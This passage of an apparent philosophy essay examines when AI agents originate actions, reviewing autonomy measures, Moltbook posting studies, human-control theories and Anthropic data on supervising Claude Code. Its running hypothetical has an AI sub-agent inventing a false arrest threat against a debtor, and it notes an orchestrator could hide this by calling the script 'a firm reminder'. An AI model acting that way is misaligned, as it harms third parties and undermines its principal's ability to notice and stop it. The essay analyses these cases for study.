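*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to simulated agents. Each agent had up to eight on/off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. Blocks fell diagonally through a small grid, one at a time, and the agent moved left or right along the bottom to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor was on when a block was directly above it, so an agent needed memory to tell which way a block was moving.

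In the baseline condition, agents had two sensors and had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. In the one-sensor condition, agents had the same task but only one sensor. In the hard condition, agents had both sensors but had to catch blocks of widths one and four and avoid those of widths two and three. For each condition, the researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 agents for 30,000 generations, starting from random genomes. Agents that did better had more offspring.

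The researchers then identified the direct causes of the agents' movements, the causes of those causes, and so on, until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 steps. One agent moved right at two moments for different reasons. A sensor connected to both motors contributed to only one of these movements, which can't be seen from the wiring alone.

Agents from both the one-sensor and hard conditions had longer and stronger causal chains than agents from the baseline. But only the one-sensor condition raised the internal share, the fraction of total causal strength that came from internal nodes rather than sensors. Agents from the hard condition relied more on both their internal nodes and their sensors, so their internal share stayed about the same.

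The rise in the one-sensor condition is weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on only 11 of the condition's 50 populations, because the others didn't produce agents that succeeded in more than 80% of trials. In the baseline and hard conditions, 49 and 48 populations did. Juel and colleagues also divided each joint cause by counting nodes. If a sensor and two internal nodes together caused a movement, two thirds of the cause's strength counted as internal, regardless of how much each node contributed. If all nodes took part equally, an agent with four internal nodes would have an internal share of 80% with one sensor and 67% with two. The share could therefore have risen partly because there were fewer sensors to count.

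A high internal share also doesn't imply that an agent started anything. A doorbell's signal could pass through three internal nodes in sequence between the button and the bell. The direct cause of the ringing would then be entirely internal, as would three of the four steps in the chain, but the doorbell would still only be reacting to the button, after a delay. The experiment does show that agents rely more on stored information when their senses give them less to go on. That is one part of autonomy, but the agents could do this without having any goal except the one the researchers selected for.

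### Predicting a system from its own past

A different approach looks at a system's behaviour over time instead of at one action. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed to measure how much a system's present state tells us about its next state once we already know the history of its environment:

A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the history of the environment. H is uncertainty in bits, so it is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome we can predict with certainty. The measure is the uncertainty about the next state when we know only the environment's history, minus the uncertainty when we also know the system's present state.

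Four simple devices show how this works. We assume that nobody knows whether the beacon and the lamp were on to begin with.

| Device | Uncertainty, knowing the environment | Uncertainty, also knowing the present state | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that a machine tosses every second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell that rings whenever someone presses a button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beacon that goes on and off every second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
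| Lamp that each press of a button turns on or off | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random system gets zero because its past has no influence on what it does next. This result is sensible and fits Strawson's point that chance doesn't make an action one's own. The bell gets zero because the environment fully determines it. But a clockwork system like the beacon gets the highest score possible for a device with two states. A clock hand with twelve positions would get log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so the measure has the same trouble with clocks as the criterion of endogenous activity. The measure mostly reflects memory, and Bertschinger (2009), in a summary also titled *Autonomy*, himself noted a close relationship between the measure and memory.

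The lamp scores as high as the beacon, although it never changes unless someone presses the button. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this kind of problem, writing that the measure works well only if the environment and the system's state don't combine to produce an effect that neither would produce alone. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) deals with it by splitting the measure into the information the system's own state provides by itself and the information it provides only in combination with the environment. If someone is as likely as not to press the button in any given second, the lamp's whole score comes from the combination, while the beacon's comes entirely from its own state.

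Autonomy is also hard to measure in systems that act on their environment. Suppose a program writes its plans to a file and reads them back before each step. If we count the file as part of the environment, its contents already predict what the program will do, and the program's measured autonomy falls to zero. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history. Usually, though, the system and its environment influence each other, and we can't tell from observation alone which of them produced a pattern. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore also defined a version of the measure based on interventions, for cases where we know how the system and its environment are connected.

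*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many such measures on 97 simulated agents that had all evolved to follow a path through a grid. In one condition, the symbols for left and right turns always meant the same thing. In the two others, their meanings changed from trial to trial, so it helped to remember the current ones. Bertschinger's measure was close to zero for the first group and about 1 bit for the others, with little variation within each group. Albantakis also calculated the internal share of the direct causes, dividing joint causes according to how much each part added rather than by counting nodes. This share varied widely among agents that faced the same task, and it did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. The two measures evidently capture different things, so there is no single answer to how much of an action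 came from inside, even for a system small enough to analyse completely.

### Changing the consequences

Neither measure distinguishes a clock from an animal that does things for a purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a test that does. Under this test, something is an agent if changing the consequences of its behaviour would change how it behaves. Suppose a rat presses the left lever in its cage because that lever delivers food. If we rewire the cage so that the right lever delivers the food instead, the rat will switch levers once it has had time to find out. A clock's hands will keep turning in the same direction whatever we connect them to.

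The test adds a second layer of variables to the causal model. Each ordinary variable, such as which lever the rat presses or whether food arrives, gets a mechanism variable that represents the rule by which it depends on the others. The experimenter then changes the rules one at a time and records which other rules change in response. If the rat's rule for choosing a lever changes whenever the experimenter changes the rule that connects levers to food, the press is a decision. Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm that constructs the two-layer graph from such experiments, and another that uses the graph to identify the agents' decisions and goals.

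The test would rule out the pothole from the last section, which was strongly linked to a crash but would not have moved if crashes had become less likely. In the invoice case, the result depends on which consequences we change and how long we wait. Suppose threats stop working because frightened debtors call a lawyer and refuse to pay. The sub-agent passes if it sees the payment records and switches to polite reminders, but without access to them it will keep writing threats and fail. A developer who retrains the model on those records may eventually get one that writes polite reminders, so the model and its training together would pass. If Dana's system pays the freelancer by the call, he will read out the script whether or not debtors pay, but he will stop if the calls no longer earn him anything.

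According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the result of Kenton's algorithm depends on how the modeller draws the graph, since it can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent what the agent wants, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead proposes a measure of degree, based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal.

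A graded measure seems preferable for systems that adapt to some consequences and not to others. But whether the measure is graded or all-or-nothing, it describes the system in general. Even a rat that meets the test makes involuntary movements, such as sneezing, so we would need something like causal strength to find out whether a particular movement came from the part of the rat that pursues goals.

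### Systems too large to analyse completely

Nobody can calculate causal strength exhaustively for a language model. If n nodes could have contributed to an action, the calculation has to cover 2ⁿ − 1 sets of nodes and, for each set, every possible state of the nodes. The agents in the block-catching experiment had at most six sensors and internal nodes in total, so there were at most 63 sets and 64 states. With 300 nodes there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large language model computes millions of intermediate values for each word it produces, and each of them can take many more than two states.

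Bertschinger's measure is easier to estimate because it needs only a record of what the system and its environment did. When Ingel and colleagues did not know the probabilities governing an agent, they counted how often each combination of states occurred. This works for a small simulated world. But a language model's state includes the text it has received so far, and a long conversation almost never occurs twice, so the counts would be too low to estimate probabilities.

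Researchers who study language models therefore change a few chosen things at a time. In activation patching, they copy some of the internal values from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. They can also edit the model's instructions without changing its internals. In the invoice case, one could run the script-writing sub-agent 100 times with the orchestrator's instruction to "be firm" and 100 times without it. If it wrote a threat in 60 runs with the instruction and 5 without, the instruction would account for most of the threats. If the numbers were 60 and 57, it would account for hardly any of them. Such experiments are useful for measuring the effects of factors someone thought of changing, but those effects don't add up to a share of the action that came from inside the system.

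Even this requires access to the system. Outsiders usually have only a log of what it did and when.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post in an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate those that agents had started from those that people had prompted.

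The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals, which were at least four hours for Moltbook. Each time it woke, the agent checked the forum and decided whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent running only on its heartbeat would post at regular intervals, and that human intervention would make the timing less regular. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average.

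Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The gaps average four hours for both, but the coefficient of variation is about 0.2 for the regular account and 1.3 for the irregular one. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Li collected 226,938 posts made by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Of these accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times and could be classified. Li classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as somewhere in between. Li also identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Crustafarianism, the talk of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency all started with irregular accounts.

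The method's weakest step is inferring human influence from irregular timing. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, without human interference, posts on a random half of those occasions. Its coefficient would be about 0.7, placing it in the middle group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that always writes three posts in quick succession when it wakes would score 1.4, so Li would classify it as human-influenced. An agent therefore looks less autonomous the more it decides for itself whether and how much to post. The accounts in the autonomous group also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times.

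Li acknowledged having no accounts whose true status was known. The timing was not significantly associated with promotional language and similar features of the posts, or with the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. The main check was therefore a shutdown after the security flaw came to light. All agents lost their login credentials, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to confirm the classification. But every agent needed a person to log it back in, so the result may show only which owners were paying attention. Li also contradicts this result in another passage, which has the regular agents returning first because they did not need a person to log them in. The shutdown's length is given as 44 hours, but its stated start and end are about 68 hours apart.

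Li also attributed the manifestos against humanity to people, although the first one came from an account in the middle group. Li's reason was that such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, as one would expect if they had depended on human effort. However, 474 of the 629 accounts that Li had classified as autonomous early on also posted nothing in the later period, so a theme could have disappeared because the agents that started it had stopped posting.

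The speed of an account's posts is better evidence that software wrote them. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a Moltbook account called eudaemon_0 that produced 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly a fifth of the gaps between them were shorter than a second, and some comments of more than 500 characters appeared within thousandths of a second of each other, which is faster than any person can type. But a person can write a script that posts that fast, and Li found four accounts, probably run by one operator, that together produced about a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study.

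Regular timing doesn't show that an agent started its posts either. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook and scheduled them to wake every 20 minutes. Each time, a short prompt told the agent to read a file and carry out its seven steps in order, which included replying to any comments on its posts. Li's method would probably classify such an agent as autonomous if it posted every time it woke, even though people had set the timer and written the instructions.

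## Keeping control of what the other contributors do

The condition of control concerns powers to steer or stop an action, which someone may have even if they did not start it. In the invoice case, Dana did not think of the threat, but she could have forbidden threats or called off the collection.

### Causing and controlling

Frankfurt used the example of a driver coasting downhill to distinguish causing a movement from controlling it. Gravity alone moves the car. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the brake or turn the wheel. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. If he fell asleep, the car might follow the same path, but nobody would be guiding it.

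Frankfurt used the same idea to distinguish actions from other bodily movements. A woman's pupils widen when the light fades. The widening serves a purpose, and her body corrects it if something disturbs it, but she does not make the corrections herself, so the widening is not her action. Similarly, Davidson's climber was not guiding his hand when his grip loosened.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) concludes from such cases that philosophers should stop trying to fix causal theories of action and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. Elsewhere, Di Nucci argues that the guidance view conflicts with Frankfurt's earlier example of a person whom an intervener would have forced to act if they had not done so themselves.

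The guidance view is attractive for things people do without thinking, such as changing gear on a familiar road. According to *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), philosophers have recently developed it to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions, but their versions are problematic. One difficulty is that control can't by itself make someone the originator, because many people can intervene in things they aren't doing. A police officer who watches a burglar climb through a window, and could easily arrest him, has not burgled the house. Al is a better candidate for originator of the car's movement than the officer is for the burglary, because Al got into the car and wants to go down the hill.

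Dennett defined control more generally in *Elbow Room* (1984). A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A hobbyist controls a model aeroplane if she can make it climb, turn and land as she likes. The wind pushes the plane around but doesn't control it, because the wind doesn't want anything. Dennett added that a controller needs feedback. NASA engineers cannot control a spacecraft that has drifted out of reach, even though sunlight reflected from the earth still affects it slightly.

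Control comes in degrees under this definition. For example, a neighbour who can cut the power to a stereo can silence it but cannot choose the song.

### Responding to reasons

A hypnotist may completely control a man in Dennett's sense, but that doesn't settle whether the man also controls what he does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza addressed this question in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They used "guidance control" to mean something narrower than Frankfurt did, with two requirements.

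First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least one possible situation in which the same process would lead him to act differently for a good reason. The freelancer meets this requirement if he would read out the threat even if a friend told him it was rude, but would leave it out if a lawyer warned him of a 500-dollar fine. If he saw a 500-dollar fine as a reason to stop but not a 5,000-dollar fine, others could not make sense of his pattern of reasons.

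Second, the process must be the person's own. He must have come to see himself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target of praise and blame for it. A man acting on desires a hypnotist has just planted does not meet this requirement, and neither does Plum when neuroscientists manipulate him directly.

We can test whether the script-writing sub-agent meets the first requirement by telling it that nobody has contacted the police, or that false threats of arrest are illegal, and seeing whether it still writes the threat. The second requirement is harder to test, because a model can write that it accepts responsibility whenever someone asks it to, and that is poor evidence of how it regards itself. But that requirement matters mainly for moral responsibility, which is what Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain. If the sub-agent would have written something else for a good reason,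 it does more than pass on an instruction, and that already matters for origination.

### Control over one's own actions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, does not require a system to have any view of itself. He counts it as having free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
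- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too specific to make the difference in this sense, because he would still have raised his arm if a few other nerve cells had fired, as long as he intended to vote "yes".

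The same test works for the sub-agent if it has a state that amounts to the aim of frightening the debtor. Suppose it writes no threat when we remove that aim, but still writes one when Dana rewords her request. Since the rewording changes most of the numbers the model computes, the aim explains the threat better than any particular set of numbers does.

A program whose exact state determines its next output seems to have no alternative possibilities. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of only what the system believes and wants may allow more than one choice, even if a complete description of the hardware would allow only one.

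List doesn't want to attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer. We can explain what these do just as well without mentioning choice, but for a sufficiently complex AI system, that may not be feasible in practice. List allows us to treat the success of an explanation that mentions choice as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On that reading, if researchers later found a better way to analyse the system, they would show that it never had free will rather than cause it to lose it.

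Even if the sub-agent meets all three conditions, other parties may control it. For example, a sergeant's intentions control his movements, but his captain can order him to go somewhere else.

### Four powers

Control over what others do combines several powers that different people may hold:

- The power to specify: settling in advance what the others are to do.
- The power to redirect: changing what they do once they have started.
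- The power to stop: ending it.
- The power to notice in time: finding out what is happening while one can still affect it.

Suppose that in the invoice case Dana can send the orchestrator new instructions or cancel the job at any time before the freelancer dials the number. The system saves the script in a log, but she won't see it unless she opens the log.

| Party | Specify | Redirect | Stop | Notice in time |
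|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes, by ruling out threats | Until the call | Until the call | Only if she opens the log |
| Orchestrator | Yes, in its instructions to the others | Until the call | Until the call | Yes, it receives the script |
| Script-writing sub-agent | Yes, it chooses the words | Only while writing | Only by not writing the threat | Yes, while writing |
| Freelancer | No | Yes, by departing from the script | Yes, by hanging up | He sees the threat but may not know it is false |
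| Company that trained the model | Only in general, through training | Not during this job | Yes, if it can cut off access | Only if it monitors the job |
| Search tool | No | No | No | No |

Five parties have some control over the threat, and one party's control need not reduce another's. When a learner drives a car with a second brake pedal for the instructor, both of them can slow it down. Similarly, Dana, the orchestrator and the freelancer can each prevent the threat without anyone's help. But to make sure that the debtor hears it, Dana would need the others to cooperate or would have to make the call herself.

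Each power is also of limited use without the others. A sleeping driver has working brakes but can't see the danger, and a passenger in the back seat may see it but can't reach the pedal. Dana is like the sleeping driver if she never opens the log. The orchestrator has all four powers, so it is a strong candidate under the condition of control, though Dana can overrule it.

### Systems that a person can switch off

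On one view, an AI system that a person can switch off never originates anything, because everything it does depends on that person letting it continue. This view has some merit. If Dana's system sends a client a polite reminder, she might well say that she reminded him, since she wanted the reminder sent and could have prevented it, like Al with his car. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, argued in 2018 that AI systems do not act independently of human beings, and preferred to describe what they do as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage the machine's activity.

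Ferreira seems at first to support this view, since he defines an autonomous agent as one over which nobody holds a mandate. A mandate is a record that a person creates, and can revoke, of what a system may do on their behalf. A self-driving car is therefore not autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The advantage of this definition is that we can usually find out who gave a system its authority without knowing how the system works inside.

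However, Ferreira distinguishes a mandate from the power to shut a system down. The company that hosts Dana's system can switch it off, but Dana holds the mandate. If nobody held a mandate, the system could be autonomous even though its owner could still shut it down. Ferreira also accepts that a system acting under a mandate can be an agent, so the mandate determines whom the system answers to but not whether it acts.

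A mandate also has limits. Ferreira holds that authority can shrink as one party delegates to the next, but cannot grow. If Dana's mandate did not allow false threats, the orchestrator could not authorize the freelancer to make one. Ferreira also points out that a system has to translate its mandate into its own goals and limits, and may get them wrong. When Dana asked the system to get the invoice paid, she may have assumed it would do so honestly. A mandate that excluded the threat would be an odd reason to say she originated it.

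The main objection to the off-switch argument is that people who can be stopped still act. If a waiter insults a customer while his manager stands nearby and could have sent him home, the insult is still the waiter's. One could reply that the waiter has purposes of his own, whereas an AI system has only those that people gave it. But this reply depends on where the system's goals came from, not on the off switch.

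The argument also identifies too many originators. The electricity supplier, the company that runs the system and Dana could each have cut the system off before the call, but nobody would say that the electricity supplier threatened the debtor. In Dennett's terms, someone with only an off switch can drive the system into just one of the states they might want.

Many systems do nothing until someone prompts them, which doesn't rule out agency. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Its commanders could presumably recall it at any moment, but until they did, it would be deciding how to respond.

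A person's ability to stop an action seems to matter less than what they knew and wanted. If Dana reads the script and lets the call go ahead because she likes it, the threat is partly hers. If she had no way of seeing the script, being able to cancel the job connects her to the threat hardly more than being able to cut the power connects the electricity supplier to it.

### Tracking and tracing

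Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this thought in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Drawing on Fischer and Ravizza, the two philosophers proposed two conditions for such control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

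Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system all the time. A lift carries people without an operator, but it responds to what its passengers and builders want, and engineers who understand it are responsible for its safety. By contrast, a soldier who fires whenever a light turns red, without knowing how the machine selects its targets, is involved in every shot but may lack meaningful control.

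If Dana would never have wanted a false threat, the system failed to track her reasons when it produced one. It is less clear whether the system met the tracing condition, because Dana may not know that models sometimes invent such things. Somebody at the company that trained the model may know this from tests and accept responsibility for the consequences, and the system could then meet the condition through that person. It would still have failed to track anyone's reasons, so nobody had meaningful control over the threat, even though several people could have stopped it.

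A failure of human control strengthens the case that a system originated an action only if there are other grounds for thinking that the system acts, such as List's conditions. The threat went against the reasons of everyone involved, but that alone does not show that it was the system's own action, since a lift that gets stuck between floors also goes against everyone's reasons without originating anything.

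### Levels of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted a scale for self-driving cars to AI systems in general:

| Level | What the system does | What its principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
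| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Provides input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it outside those circumstances |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the tool-using language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at A.3, and Waymo's self-driving car at A.4. AlphaGo chooses all its moves without help, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. The scale therefore applies to the whole activity, and a system at a middle level may still have made a particular choice entirely by itself.

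Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that a system can become more autonomous only if external direction or oversight becomes less frequent and weaker. Frequency and strength are worth keeping separate because Al, Frankfurt's driver, never intervenes but could stop the car at once. If we count only interventions, we can't distinguish a principal who is content with what the system does from one who isn't paying attention.

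### How people supervise a programming agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about this from records of how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and agents that customers built on its models. One part of the study used a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, and another used 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents, such as running a program or sending a message.

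At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without asking at all in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

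Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In terms of the four powers, experienced users specify less and rely more on noticing, redirecting and stopping. That is plausible, but Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. People who complete 750 sessions and people who give up after ten may also have differed from the start.

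Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than preventing a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it did so most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and sometimes to get approval before acting (11%). These stops give users a chance to exercise control they might otherwise have missed, but that control then depends partly on the system's judgement of when to ask.

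Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by customers' agents. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are uncertain because Claude itself classified the actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later, which could make human involvement look rarer than it is.

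### Approval by habit

Someone who approves every request without reading it still has a working button for refusing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

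Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

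The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. The decline over a session fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, although testers who never read the requests may have been more likely to get through 50 of them. Even so, 17% is a low rate for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

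Frankfurt's account allows for habitual approval, as long as something unusual would break the habit. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but she guides the movement because she would notice if the lever stuck. For most of the testers, even a dangerous command did not break the habit. They could still stop the agent, but they were no more ready to do so than a driver who has dozed off. They may still be to blame for not paying attention, but that is different from being in control at the time.

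Suppose Dana's system asks for permission before each step. After she has approved sixty searches and drafts, it asks to place the call with the attached script, and she clicks "yes" without opening the script. She has authorised the call, but her click is weak evidence that she controlled what the freelancer would say. She might have paid more attention if the system had shown her a plan that included a threat of arrest. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, though people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach. If the orchestrator's request had described the script only as "a firm reminder", Dana might have approved it even if she had been careful, because the orchestrator would have controlled what she could notice.

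## Whether another could have taken the agent's place

The freelancer in the invoice case could have refused to make the call, but the orchestrator might then have hired someone else to read out the same script. It seems odd to call him the originator of the threat if it would have reached the debtor anyway. This is the thought behind the condition of non-substitutability, which has three readings:

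- Necessity: the outcome would not have occurred without this party.
- Scarcity: nobody else could have filled this party's role.
- Distinctiveness: someone else in the role would have acted differently.

Suppose the only doctor on a small island gives a patient with pneumonia the standard antibiotic. The patient would have died without her, and nobody else could have treated him, but any other doctor would have prescribed the same drug. Her treatment was necessary and her skills were scarce, but what she did was not distinctive. Now suppose a surgeon at a large hospital burns his initials into the liver he is transplanting. His skills were not scarce, because ten colleagues could have done the operation, but what he did was distinctive, because none of them would have burned their initials into the liver.

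### Two causes at once, and a cause in reserve

The but-for test checks whether an action was necessary for an outcome, so it goes wrong when the outcome could have come about in another way. Chockler and Halpern give two examples in *Responsibility and Blame*. In the first, eleven people all vote for the same candidate. He would still have won if any single vote were removed, so under the but-for test nobody's vote caused his victory. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause either. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the outcome before the other can.

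Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation handles both examples. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some altered situation. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, each of the remaining six votes would have decided the election. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw.

Without a further restriction, Billy's throw would be a cause too, since the bottle would have depended on him if Suzy had not thrown. To exclude it, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits the bottle:

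SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their hits, and BS for the shattering. Suzy's rock got there first, so BH is actually 0. Halpern and Pearl require that, in the altered situation, a cause still produce the outcome when we reset any step between them to its actual value. If we remove Suzy's throw and reset BH to 0, the bottle doesn't shatter even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw passes this test because her rock actually hit the bottle.

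*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares the definition with a similar remedy from law, Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Any six of the eleven votes suffice, and all six are needed, so each vote counts as a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern used the number of alterations to measure how much each cause mattered:

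degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes we must make before the outcome depends on this party. A party that is not a cause scores 0.

| Vote | Changes before one vote is decisive (k) | Score of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 8 to 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are not shares of a fixed total, since those of the six majority voters in the closest election add up to 6.

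Suzy's score depends on the model. If the model has variables only for the throws and the bottle, we have to remove Billy's throw before hers becomes decisive, so k is 1 and she scores 1/2. In the longer model we can leave Billy's throw in and hold BH at 0. That is its actual value, so holding it there doesn't count as a change, k is 0, and she scores 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that we are then imagining that Billy misses, which he never does. If we rule out such situations, she scores 1/2 again.

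In a simple model of the invoice case with nine other callers ready to step in, the freelancer would score 1/10, and his score would fall with each person who joined the hiring platform, even though he would have said the same words to the debtor. The formula measures how much depended on him, which is partly determined by how many other people could have made the call.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility ignores intentions and what else the person could have done, so they do not claim that it measures moral responsibility. They account for what a person knew with a separate degree of blame. This is the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. The marksman with live bullets has a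 responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. If Dana thought there was a 5% chance that her request would lead to a threat that would not otherwise have occurred, her blame would be 1/20.

### An intervener who never has to act

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) used an example with a backup to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal his intentions. He watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black might know in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other.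 As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened. Suppose Jones shoots the mayor. The mayor would have died whatever Jones was inclined to do, so Jones's decision fails the but-for test. But Black didn't originate the shooting, and it is hard to see who did if not Jones.

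One reply is that Black would have produced a different act. Frankfurt wrote that Jones "performs the same action" whether or not Black intervenes. That is true if the action is simply shooting the mayor. But if Black had controlled Jones's nerves directly, Jones would have resembled the man in Chisholm's example whose finger someone else forces onto the trigger. Only Jones's own decision could have led him to shoot the mayor for his own reasons.

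This reply seems right, but it needs some limit on which details can be included in the description of an action. With enough detail, every contributor becomes irreplaceable. For example, only the freelancer could have read out the threat in his own voice, with his cold. A defender of the reply therefore needs a reason to include Jones's motives and leave out the freelancer's cold. The reason could be that, under the standard theory of action, a person's reasons are part of what makes a movement an action, while a cold is not.

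*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a related reply, the flicker of freedom response. Black can act only on some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, so Jones could still either give that sign or not. If the sign is a twitch, though, this is not much of an alternative, because twitching is involuntary.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People also excuse what they do by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover observed that a hired killer could give the same excuse.

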